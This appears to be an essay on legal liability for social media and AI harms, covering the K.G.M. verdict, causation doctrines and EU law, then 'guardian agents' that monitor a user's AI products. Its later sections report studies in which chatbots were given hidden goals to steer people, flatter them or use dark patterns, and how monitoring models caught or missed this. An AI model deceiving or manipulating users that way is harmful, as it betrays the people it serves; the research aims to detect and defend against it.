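K.G.M. began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She told the jury that she was on social media "all day long" as a child, the Butler Eagle reported. She also used TikTok and Snapchat, and she sued the companies behind all four platforms. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial*, she alleged that features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, likes and push notifications fostered compulsive use, and that this contributed to depression, anxiety, body-image difficulties and self-harm.

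Her lawyers focused on features because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law, generally protects platforms from liability for what other people post. Under Judge Carolyn Kuhl's rulings, a company isn't liable if the content of a video harms a child, but it may be liable if a negligently designed feature keeps the child watching compulsively, whatever the videos are about.

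### What the experts had not separated

Before the trial, the companies asked Kuhl to exclude eleven experts who would testify that social media can harm young people. They complained that the experts had not separated the effects of design from those of content. The psychiatrist Kara Bagot, for example, couldn't name a study in which people saw the same posts with different features. She said content is "sort of intertwined with the features".

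In the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), Kuhl admitted Bagot's testimony, except for her opinions on what the companies knew or intended. Kuhl explained that these experts only had to address whether platforms can cause this type of harm, and didn't have to show that content can't cause it too. The jury would decide what had harmed a particular plaintiff. Kuhl compared this to an employee becoming depressed after a wrongful dismissal while also going through a divorce. Jurors often have to decide how much of such a depression came from the dismissal.

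Another of Kuhl's reasons is less convincing. Many of the studies had found harm regardless of what participants were viewing, and she thought this tended to suggest that design was the cause. But if most teenagers' feeds contain upsetting material, a study that doesn't control for content could find harm even if infinite scroll had no effect. The experiment that Bagot couldn't name would be much better evidence.

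The companies also objected that the experts treated the platforms as a group. Kuhl answered that the companies hadn't shown their platforms to be so different that studying them together was unreliable. YouTube and Snap had described some differences, but she had no evidence of which features each platform had and when. Dated records of each product's design would have helped show this.

Kuhl relied on an earlier California decision about a railway worker exposed to diesel exhaust. The appeal court had held that an expert needn't cite a study that reached exactly the same conclusion. This would help Dana, because no published experiment appears to have tested every combination of an assistant, a recommender and a companion. But in another case Kuhl discussed, the courts excluded an expert who had relied on one study to claim that a diabetes drug carried a risk and ignored others that found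 no such risk.

In November 2025 Kuhl refused to dismiss the claims against any of the four companies before trial. In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025), she called Bagot's testimony about features that TikTok shared with other platforms "directly relevant" to the claim against TikTok. Bagot thought those features could cause harms like K.G.M.'s, and K.G.M. had used them, so a jury had to decide whether they had harmed her. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, argued that K.G.M. had mental health problems before she joined TikTok, but Kuhl replied that TikTok could still have made them worse. She also refused to dismiss the claim against Snap, which had argued that K.G.M.'s problems had many other documented causes.

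This approach lets a plaintiff use the same evidence against every platform that shares a feature, but it doesn't provide a way to measure what each platform added.

### The verdict

TikTok and Snap settled days before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. On 25 March 2026, the jury answered the same seven questions about each company. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for Meta records the jury's findings that the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that it failed to warn adequately of the danger, and that each was a "substantial factor" in causing K.G.M.'s harm. A second *Verdict Form* (2026) has the same answers for YouTube.

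California's standard jury instructions define a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but Thomson Reuters (2026) emphasises that it doesn't have to be the only cause. Conduct usually isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

A company can be liable even if its contribution to the harm was small. In Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, a 1997 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff needn't prove which company's fibres started a cancer, only that exposure to the defendant's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in the risk of developing the disease. The jury had assigned Owens-Illinois only 1.2% of the fault.

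K.G.M.'s jury awarded $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, which comes to $2.1 million and $900,000. It also found that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, which allowed it to add punitive damages. According to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026), these came to another $3 million, split in roughly the same proportion. The Daily Journal reported that the jurors voted 10–2 on negligence and harm and 9–3 on the damages and their division. California requires at least nine votes for a civil verdict.

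### What the 70% measures

The *Verdict Form* on damages had lines for only Meta and YouTube, and the two percentages had to add up to 100%. TikTok, Snap, K.G.M.'s family and everything else in her life therefore got no share. The 70% is Meta's share of the responsibility the jury could divide between these two companies, not the share of her depression that Instagram caused.

California courts can assign a share of fault to someone who isn't part of the lawsuit. In DaFonte v. Up-Right (1992), a mechanical grape harvester injured a teenager, and the California Supreme Court held that his employer's share of the fault counted in dividing liability even though he couldn't sue the employer. But the defendant has to show that the absent party was at fault. An innocent cause, such as an inherited tendency to depression, gets no share of fault, although it may affect how much harm the jury attributes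 to the defendants.

If K.G.M.'s jury could have assigned shares to TikTok and Snap, and had given each 20% and split the remaining 60% between Meta and YouTube in the same 70:30 ratio as before, Meta would have got 42% and YouTube 18%. Meta and YouTube would each have owed only their own share of the damages for emotional harm, or $1.8 million together of a $3 million award. Jury percentages differ from Shapley shares because jurors don't have to estimate what would have happened under each combination of platforms.

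The argument that won K.G.M.'s case would be hard to apply to a changed belief. Her lawyers focused on features that could cause harm regardless of what she watched. Dana's rating rose largely because of what the videos and replies said about one investment. Her claim against the video company therefore looks like a complaint about other people's content, which Section 230 generally shields platforms from. Dana could try to blame autoplay, but she watched 150 videos in six months, less than one a day, which hardly suggests compulsive use.

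Section 230 probably protects the assistant and the companion less, because their own models write the replies. Their developers could still argue that the First Amendment protects those replies as speech.

### Appeals and a second trial with no verdict

On 9 June 2026, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. According to The American Bazaar (2026), she said that Section 230 doesn't address the companies' design choices and that the jury had repeatedly been told not to consider content. *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), published by the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her as finding enough evidence that Instagram's features were a substantial factor.

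Meta and YouTube both filed notices of appeal in July. YouTube had argued at trial that it isn't a social media platform, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In its motion for a new trial, YouTube argued that its likes, notifications and curated feeds are protected speech. The companies may also dispute the evidence on causation, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Civil appeals in California often take more than a year, so the verdict may remain in doubt well into 2027.

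ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports Meta's claim that teen mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". This may be true, but it's a poor defence under a test that doesn't require a single cause. If that defence succeeded, a person harmed by several apps together might be unable to recover damages from any of them.

A second trial, brought by two teenagers against the same four companies, could have shown how another jury would divide responsibility. YouTube, TikTok and Meta settled, with Meta doing so during jury selection. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reported that Snap settled on 2 November, so there was no second verdict. If Snap had gone on alone and the judge had used a similar form, it would have listed only Snap, and the jury could only have assigned Snap 100% of the responsibility.

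### Tools for overlapping causes

Courts have other ways to deal with several possible causes, and some fit Dana's case better than others. They usually start with the but-for test. In Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital, an English case from the 1960s, a hospital doctor refused to see a night watchman who was vomiting after drinking tea. The man died of arsenic poisoning. The hospital had been negligent, but he would probably have died even with prompt treatment, so it wasn't liable for his death.

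If Dana needed a push of at least 10 points to invest, the but-for test would again identify only the video company as a cause. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many US courts, addresses a similar problem in its Restatement (Third) of Torts. In its example, three people carelessly lean on a parked car, which rolls off a mountain. Any two of them could have moved the car, but one alone could not. The Institute counts all three as causes because each was necessary to a group that was sufficient to move it. The assistant and the companion would count for the same reason, since either one's push would total at least 10 points when combined with the recommender's, which would not be enough alone.

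Dana would also have to prove causation on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely than not. The claims against the assistant's developer and the video company would meet this standard by the earlier estimates. The claim against the companion's developer would be too close to call, because the minimum chance of causation was only about 50%.

Alternative liability applies when one of several careless people caused the harm and the victim can't tell which. In Summers v. Tice (1948), two hunters fired in the direction of a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court ruled that each shooter had to prove the pellet wasn't his, and that both were liable if neither could. This doesn't fit Dana's main complaint, in which all three products contributed. It might help if either the assistant or an AI search engine had invented a tax advantage, both had handled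 the question carelessly, and the logs no longer showed which one had done so. Moving the burden of proof to the companies would also give them a reason to keep their logs.

Market-share liability goes further. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), a woman had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug many companies made to the same formula. She couldn't identify the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay according to its share unless it could show that it hadn't made the DES her mother took. Dana, by contrast, knows which products were involved, and they aren't interchangeable. A popular assistant may have had little effect on Dana, while a small companion app had a large one, so market share would be a bad guide to what each company caused.

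The closest fit is the rule for an indivisible injury, which can't sensibly be separated into parts. In Landers v. East Texas Salt Water Disposal Co. (1952), two companies' pipelines broke at about the same time, and salt water from both flowed into a man's lake and killed his fish. He couldn't show which company had killed which fish. The Texas Supreme Court allowed him to hold both companies liable for the whole loss, although they had acted independently. Half of Dana's 24-point rise appeared only when products combined, and the decision to invest can't be divided into an assistant's part and a recommender's part.

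When several companies are liable, a court has to decide what happens if one can't pay. Under joint and several liability, the injured person can collect everything from any of them, and that company can usually seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each pays only its own share. In Walt Disney World v. Wood (1987), a woman's fiancé drove into the back of her car on a racing attraction. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney. Florida's Supreme Court upheld a judgment that made Disney pay 86% of her damages, everything except her own share. Florida has since largely abolished joint and several liability.

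Suppose Dana's $10,000 loss is recoverable, and a court assigns 40% of it to the assistant's developer, 40% to the video company and 20% to the companion's developer, which is bankrupt. Dana would collect the full $10,000 under joint and several liability, but $8,000 under several liability. Both amounts would usually fall if the court also found Dana partly at fault. California combines the two systems by making defendants jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills, while each pays only its own share for emotional harm.

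### When no company was at fault alone

These tools generally divide a loss among parties who did something wrong. The K.G.M. jury had to find each company negligent before it considered percentages. If Dana's three products were all reasonably designed, a court normally wouldn't divide the loss, even with perfect evidence of what each product caused.

An exception in nuisance law fits Dana's situation well. In Lambton v Mellish (1894), two rival caterers near an English common each played an organ to attract visitors, and a neighbour complained about the noise. The judge said that if each man knew what the other was doing and the combined noise was unlawful, the neighbour could sue either of them, even if one organ alone would have been acceptable. An earlier judge had similarly observed that a hundred wheelbarrows could block a path even if one left there might inconvenience nobody.

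Nuisance law protects people's use of land, so Dana couldn't use this rule directly. But a court could apply the same reasoning to negligence by asking whether a reasonable company would have allowed for the other products its users were likely to have. On the K.G.M. verdict forms, jurors already had to decide whether each platform was likely to be dangerous when minors used it in a "reasonably foreseeable" way. Using several platforms in the same week is foreseeable. Unlike the caterers, who could hear each other's organs, Dana's companies had no information about their combined effect.

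Dana would face another obstacle in the United States, where negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims from businesses that lost income after a gas leak but suffered no injury or property damage. Dana might have a better claim if one of the companies had made a false statement or taken on the role of a financial adviser.

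### Chatbot suits with several defendants

Ramirez, in *How a $6M Verdict Led to Meta's $18B Settlement*, reports that lawyers are also using the design argument against the chatbot companies Character.AI and OpenAI. Some of these suits name more than one company, but for a different reason than K.G.M.'s suit did.

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a Florida mother sued the company, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. The founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided how to divide responsibility among the defendants.

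A suit filed in California in December 2025 is closer to Dana's case in that it concerns changed beliefs. The estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her and himself. The estate is suing OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and Microsoft, which it accuses of approving the release of an unsafe model.

In both suits, the defendants allegedly had different roles in producing one chatbot. The claims could help a court decide when the supplier of a shared foundation model is liable alongside an app's developer. Neither suit raises the problem of dividing a loss between separate products that influenced the same person.

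### Several liable parties in EU law

In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under Article 12, if two or more businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can hold them jointly and severally liable. National law governs what the businesses can recover from one another. Under Article 13, a company can't reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage, though the injured person's own fault can reduce it.

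Under the directive, the maker of a defective component can be liable along with the maker of the finished product, so the supplier of a foundation model could be liable too. A court can also presume a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely.

When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider how other products that people can be expected to use with it might foreseeably affect it. This rule fits an assistant that imports bad notes from a competitor's memory, but it less clearly covers two apps that affect each other only through Dana.

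Each product still has to be defective, however, and Dana's $10,000 wouldn't qualify because the directive covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data, but not purely financial loss. K.G.M.'s kind of harm has a better chance, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but abandoned it in 2025. Dana would mostly have to rely on national law to recover the lost savings.

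### Whether the AI Act reaches a joint effect

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It covers techniques with that aim or that effect. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the Act doesn't itself give victims a right to compensation.

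The ban concerns "an AI system" that uses such a technique, so it most naturally requires a regulator to find the technique in one system. On that reading, three systems that each stay within the rules don't break the ban by having a large effect together. The Act's introductory recitals mention harms that may accumulate over time, which could cover thousands of small manipulations by one recommender, but they don't mention harms that accumulate across separate companies' products.

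A joint effect could still matter if one system did use a banned technique. Suppose Dana's companion used guilt to keep Dana talking about the investment, and this caused serious harm only because the recommender was pushing in the same direction. The companion's developer might point to a recital that allows for outside factors a provider couldn't reasonably foresee or control. That argument would be weak if the developer knew most of its users also watched recommended videos.

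Common ownership could also change the answer. If one company ran the assistant and the companion with shared memory and a shared model, a regulator could argue that they were one AI system and judge their combined effect on Dana. If the company ran them separately, the regulator would probably have to find a banned technique in one or the other.

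## Running a guardian agent on the user's side

A court can act only after Dana has lost money. A guardian agent, software that monitors a user's dealings with AI systems on the user's behalf, might have warned Dana in the third month. It would do much of the measuring, recording and testing that an investigator does, while the change was still under way.

*Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) proposed "Attention Guardians" that would choose content for a person. A language model can interpret a post or video directly, so such a guardian wouldn't need to track people's behaviour to predict what they would like. Lazar would also let it be modestly paternalistic, as long as it was open about this. Dana needs only a guardian that would watch for a combined push from the three products and tell Dana about it. The products could carry on as before.

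### What the guardian can observe

Gosmar and Dahl propose running a monitor beside one agent, putting it in the path of all messages, or sending it a copy of each message. Dana can't install anything on the three companies' servers, so a guardian would most likely work from copies taken from Dana's own screen. Copying adds no delay, but the guardian can't stop a message before Dana reads it.

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) shows how to collect such copies. Its software takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks, and a model that handles images and text describes what changed. Another component copies notifications. Neither component needs an app's cooperation, so a companion app from a tiny firm is as easy to observe as a large video site.

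The closest existing system to a cross-product guardian is Coco, a desktop assistant described in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026). It is designed to follow everything on a person's screen, in any program, and to offer help at suitable moments. It discards screenshots that barely differ from the last one it kept, and the observing part can run on a single high-end graphics card without sending raw screenshots elsewhere. When ten people used it for a week, its F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 on a scale from 0 to 1, where both missed moments and unwanted interruptions lower the score. Coco still misjudged many moments after a week of learning about each person, and detecting undue influence is probably harder than detecting when someone wants help.

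Screen capture would also miss anything that was never displayed, such as the warning video that the recommender ranked 31st. It would miss anything on a device without the software, and Dana mostly uses a phone, which has far less computing power than Coco's desktop hardware. *MobileMem* (2026) describes a memory for phones in which each app keeps its own detailed record and the system's assistant draws on all of them. This would save a lot of computing, but the guardian would then depend on summaries supplied by the apps it was monitoring.

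### One format for three products

The guardian can store a video title, a chat reply or a notification as text and log each one as an exposure, with the time, product, topic and Dana's response. The entry will not include the model version or the hidden ranking.

Coco's memory stores timestamped observations and general statements about the user, and links each statement to the observations that support it. The links are worth copying because they would let a user check a guardian's warnings. Dana's guardian, for example, could store the statement "three apps bring up the same investment most days" and link it to the 45 entries behind it.

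Some statements will be wrong, especially those about Dana's character. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews 22 AI agents and recommends that users be able to inspect and edit what an agent remembers about them. It also recommends that regulators stop developers from burying these controls in a menu.

### Scoring exposures and adding them up

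A language model on Dana's device could score each exposure on the −1 to +1 scale that an investigator's raters would use. Speed isn't a serious obstacle. Gosmar and Dahl found that a local model took several seconds to inspect a message on a laptop. At five seconds each, the 60 recommendations Dana sees in a day would take five minutes.

Accuracy is a bigger problem. In a test on 1,000 synthetic messages, half of them attacks, the better of the two models wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. If a guardian wrongly flagged Dana's recommendations at that rate, it would raise six or seven false alarms a day from the home page alone, so it shouldn't warn about single items.

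*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of AI agents, contrasts a monitor without memory with a guardian that keeps every message from each agent and judges new ones against that history. History helps distinguish a passing lapse from a trend. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), scores for concerning behaviour rose as simulated conversations went on. The 810 conversations fell into four patterns: low risk throughout, gradual escalation, early escalation, and a rise followed by recovery. Halfway through, a conversation that was getting worse could have the same score as one that was recovering.

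Keeping a separate history for each agent still isn't enough for Dana, because each product's history looks harmless. The guardian has to combine the histories, for example by running the pooled test described earlier on the three products' scores every week. That test compares Dana with similar people, but a program on one phone has no data on them. The guardian could download averages from volunteers who donate their data, which would reveal almost nothing about Dana. Otherwise, it could use Dana's first weeks as a baseline.

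The guardian has a large advantage over an investigator who arrives later, because it can ask Dana for a rating before anything has happened and repeat the question every month or so.

### Comparing the push with Dana's own aims

Products that push people towards what they already want are often working as they should, so the guardian needs to know what Dana wants. At the start, Dana might say that they want to keep six months' expenses in cash, never put more than $2,000 into one speculative investment, and learn more about investing. The wish to learn matters as much as the limits, because it shows that Dana welcomes accurate explanations.

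Software can easily overgeneralize from such statements. Zhang (2026), in *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, calls this over-association. For example, if someone objects to marketing that makes them anxious, the filter might also block educational material. Zhang's filter keeps a record of the user's preferences, which the user can correct. Dana would need the same control so that a limit on one speculative investment doesn't lead the agent to warn about every article on pensions.

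The list of aims should be short. In *The Privacy Guardian Agent*, which proposes an agent to handle privacy choices, Freiberger (2026) notes that new users lose interest when setup involves too many questions. A short list also limits the false alarms that come from testing many topics.

A user's aims can change, and the influence itself may change them. Suppose Dana raises the limit from $2,000 to $20,000 in the fourth month. If the guardian accepts the new limit at once, it will stop raising alerts just as the influence succeeds, but refusing the change would be paternalistic. A reasonable compromise is for the guardian to apply stricter limits immediately but wait two weeks before applying looser ones, showing Dana the relevant history in the meantime.

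Learning from feedback creates the same difficulty. Coco treats an accepted offer of help as a success and a rejected one as a mistake. A guardian that learned this way would stop mentioning the investment as soon as Dana became keen enough on it to dismiss the warnings. The guardian should use dismissals to learn when to interrupt, but not which subjects to drop.

### Staying silent, warning or blocking

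Freiberger's privacy agent handles routine choices itself and refers uncertain ones to the user. That wouldn't work well for influence, because uncertain cases would come up almost every week. The guardian would do better to put weak signals in a weekly summary that Dana can ignore, and to interrupt only when a strong signal coincides with a decision that is hard to reverse.

The guardian agent could warn Dana that three apps had brought up the same investment on 22 of the past 30 days, repeat Dana's $2,000 limit, and link to the entries. It needn't accuse anyone of manipulation or tell Dana what to do.

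Blocking content is harder to justify, because the assistant's explanations were accurate and hiding them could leave Dana worse informed. A delay that Dana has chosen in advance is less objectionable. Feng and colleagues favour letting users write their own rules for agents, and one such rule might hold any transfer above $5,000 for 48 hours. The rule would work even if the guardian missed the push, but the bank would have to cooperate.

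### The LLM Wardens experiment

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested simpler guardians on 120 people. Each person made four decisions, each after talking to an AI: which candidate to hire, which fund to choose, which business strategy to pick, and how much file access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest broker's fee. In the other two it was honest.

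Half of the design concerned a "warden", another language model that read the conversation and could send the person a private note after each of the AI's messages. It couldn't block anything or inspect the AI's private reasoning. It was an older, weaker model than the one it monitored.

The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the choice of fund, 39 for file access, 38 for the business strategy and 19 for hiring. The hiring result wasn't statistically significant.

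The warden also interfered with good advice, lowering the share of people who made the right decision by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was honest. Some of that drop came from the fund task, the one closest to Dana's case. The honest AI recommended the fund with the best expected return, but the warden sometimes treated this as possible manipulation and reinforced people's fear of the worst outcome. A guardian like that might have kept Dana's savings safe, but by favouring caution whether or not it was right for Dana.

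By these figures, a warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a dishonest AI and spoils 8.6 good ones in every 100 with an honest AI. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than roughly a fifth of conversations involve a hidden goal, since 8.6 ÷ (35 + 8.6) is about 0.20. In the experiment, half of them did. In ordinary life the share is surely much smaller, though a fraud can do far more harm than a missed opportunity. The 8.6 figure may overstate the harm, because people who refused an honest coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the particular files it needed.

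Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated interactions, with language models playing the people. In the main comparison, which used 9,408 of them, a warden reduced the success rate of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%. Success with honest agents also fell, by 14.8 percentage points, a larger drop than with real people. The warden's strength made little difference. Hidden goals succeeded 13.5% of the time with a weak warden, 12.8% with a medium one and 10.8% with one as capable as the model it was monitoring.

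In simulations, hidden goals succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could explain its concern than when it could only send a fixed notice of risk. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the result needs testing on humans. Telling a simulated person to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens.

### AI Watchdog and DISARM

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested when a warning should appear and how much it should demand of the reader. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. In ten of its 28 messages, the chatbot followed instructions to use a "dark pattern", which meant flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human experience, slipping in unrequested topics, or giving harmful advice. A separate open-weight model (anyone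 can download and run it) checked every message, and an animated dog barked when the model flagged a dark pattern.

The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five groups. One group had no help. Two groups read about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. The other two groups got warnings during the conversation. People in one of these groups could dismiss the warnings, while people in the other had to answer them in writing.

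| Group | Followed the chatbot's steer |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Warning they could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Warning they had to answer | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference. In one task, 50% of people without help chose a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative, compared with 13% of people who got dismissable warnings. The groups were too small to show that the other approaches don't work.

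The warnings changed what people did, but recognition of manipulation, the study's primary outcome, didn't improve significantly in any group. Across all five groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although a button for doing so was always available. People followed the chatbot's suggestion 77% of the time after flattery, the highest rate for any tactic, and flagged only 4% of the flattering messages. Users of an agreeable companion app like Dana's may therefore be the last to report a problem with it.

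In the group with dismissable warnings, the guardian agent also flagged about 4 of the 18 messages that weren't supposed to contain a dark pattern.

A larger experiment suggests how much better warnings could work if detection were perfect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief. On a 100-point scale, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards that belief without help, and 3.3 points with an interface that labelled each manipulative tactic and explained the hidden motive.

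The AI declared its tactic to the system before writing each reply, so the interface didn't have to detect anything. A real guardian would have to identify the tactics from the text alone. When Smith and colleagues tried this, a language model's labels barely agreed with those of two human readers, scoring between 0.010 and 0.106 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The humans agreed with each other only moderately, with scores between 0.352 and 0.486.

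In an early trial with 12 people, most ignored a detailed, always-visible panel and found it overwhelming. They preferred short tags next to the relevant message and a summary they could open when they wanted. If a guardian filled Dana's screen with six months of exposures, Dana would probably find the display overwhelming and ignore it too.

### No guardian yet watches for joint influence

LLM Wardens, AI Watchdog and DISARM all look for manipulation within one conversation. Dana's products didn't manipulate her in any conversation. If all three guardians had worked perfectly for six months, they would have reported almost nothing, except perhaps the companion's steady approval, while Dana's rating rose from 20 to 50.

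Existing systems each have part of what a better guardian would need. Coco observes many programs, but it does so to find chances to help. Gosmar and Dahl's system monitors several agents at once, but the agents share one conversation, and the evaluation didn't cover collusion or other patterns across agents. *ORBIT*'s guardian stores each agent's past messages but keeps the histories separate. No published system appears to observe one person's separate AI products, add up their influence over months and compare it with the person's aims.

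Researchers have paid little attention to slow influence, even by a single chatbot. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that research on manipulative chatbots has focused on behaviour visible within a session, and that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect. It calls for long-term records of conversations, paired with measurements of how the users changed. Developers would need such data from several products at once to train and test a guardian for Dana. The paper also warns against having a model infer someone's psychological state from their messages without careful validation, which is a good reason for the guardian to ask Dana directly.

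### Why most warnings would be false

Suppose someone builds such a guardian and it works fairly well. It catches 80% of the weeks in which several products are pushing a person in the same direction, and raises a false alarm in 5% of other weeks. Suppose also that these joint pushes occur in 1% of weeks. I invented these figures because nobody has measured any of them.

Out of 10,000 weeks, 100 would include a real push, and the guardian would catch 80 of them. It would also raise 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 weeks, so only 80 of its 575 warnings, or about 14%, would be right.

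For one user this means about three warnings a year, with a correct one roughly every two and a half years. A person could easily stop reading the warnings before a correct one arrives. The same calculation gives a much worse result for a guardian that judges single messages. AI Watchdog caught about 87% of the scripted dark patterns in the dismissable-warning group and flagged about 23% of the other messages. If only 1% of messages were manipulative, about 4% of the messages it flagged would be manipulative.

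Some changes to the weekly guardian help much more than others.

| Version of the guardian | Real pushes caught | False alarm rate | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Catches every real push | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| Raises fewer false alarms | 80% | 1% | 45% |
| Repeats the check, with independent errors | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Repeats the check, but half the false alarms recur | 64% | 2.5% | 21% |
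| Checks only before large transfers, when 10% of weeks contain a real push | 80% | 5% | 64% |

Catching more real pushes hardly improves the warnings, because almost all the errors come from ordinary weeks. Repeating the check on new data looks very effective if the errors are independent, but much less so if the same harmless habit sets off the alarm both times. Focusing on large, risky decisions seems the most practical improvement, though the 10% figure is also a guess.

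A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth giving if it does little harm when it is wrong. With the original figures, there are about six false warnings for every correct one, so a correct warning has to do at least six times as much good as a false one does harm. A line in a weekly summary might meet that standard. Blocking a transfer or telling Dana that an app is manipulating them probably wouldn't.

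The guardian should also report accurately how often its warnings are right. If it reported a rate of about one in seven, Dana could treat each warning as a reason to look at the evidence rather than as a conclusion.

### When the guardian becomes the problem

A guardian has more influence than any product it watches. It has access to all of them, it can intervene just before a decision, and Dana has chosen to trust it. If it talked Dana down from 50 to 20, that 30-point change would exceed the 24 points caused by the three products together. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call this kind of monitor a second layer of persuasion. Participants in the wardens study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, despite its mistakes.

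This is a good reason to limit what the guardian may say, and to measure its effect. The guardian should record its own warnings as exposures alongside all the others. With Dana's consent, it could also hold back a random half of its minor warnings, so that Dana or an auditor could compare what happened with and without them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether people still catch them. The guardian's developer could occasionally include a warning that contradicts its own linked evidence. If Dana stopped noticing these, that would be a sign of relying on the guardian too much.

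A guardian that raises no alerts can also mislead people. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes it feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative AI. Dana might treat a month without alerts as proof that there were no pushes, although a guardian that catches 80% of real pushes would miss one in five.

A guardian may also run on the same foundation model as the assistant it watches. The wardens in the human study still worked when they and the AI with the hidden goal were both Gemini models. But pressure is easier to recognise than an omission, and if the two models make correlated errors, the guardian could miss a withdrawal fee that the assistant left out. Giving the guardian a human adviser's checklist of important facts would help.

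Companies may refuse to give the guardian access. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect platforms to restrict any agent that serves users against the platforms' interests. They suggest that competition regulators could stop platforms from blocking such agents, and perhaps require platforms to provide a connection for authorised agents. Without a platform's consent, the guardian can still read the screen if the phone's operating system permits it, but a company can redesign its app to make the text harder to capture.

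Screen capture also records people who never agreed to it. If a friend messages Dana about a divorce while the companion app is open, the guardian may copy the message. The simplest protection is to capture only the AI products Dana has listed, convert the images into entries on the device, and then delete the images. This would miss the friend's remark about making money on the investment, which might have been the first influence on Dana. Dana could note such a remark by hand without storing the friend's words. Even with these protections, the guardian's record would carry the same dangers as an investigator's record.

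### Who should supply it

The maker of a guardian has interests too, and these affect which failures are likely.

| Supplier | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Has the hidden rankings and model versions of its own products | Would be judging itself, and has little data on rivals' products |
| Independent firm | No assistant or recommender of its own to protect | Needs income, and could change its aims or sell itself to a platform |
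| Public body | Could demand data by law and needs no profit | Would give the state a view of people's private beliefs |
| Software on the user's own device | Keeps the record away from everyone else | Needs capable hardware, and somebody still has to write it |

Platforms are the most likely to supply guardian agents because they already have the users, the data and the money, and people find their products convenient. *Lecture II* (2024), on the distribution of attention, predicts the same for agents that would choose what people see online. But the video company would have an incentive to build a guardian that flags the companion's flattery more readily than its own recommender's repetition. Kapoor and colleagues also fear that an agent controlled by a platform would learn enough about a user to manipulate them far more precisely than today's recommenders can.

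Lazar suggests that Apple could build a guardian independent of the big platforms. A phone maker could solve the problem of access because it controls the operating system, but it would be less independent when monitoring its own assistant.

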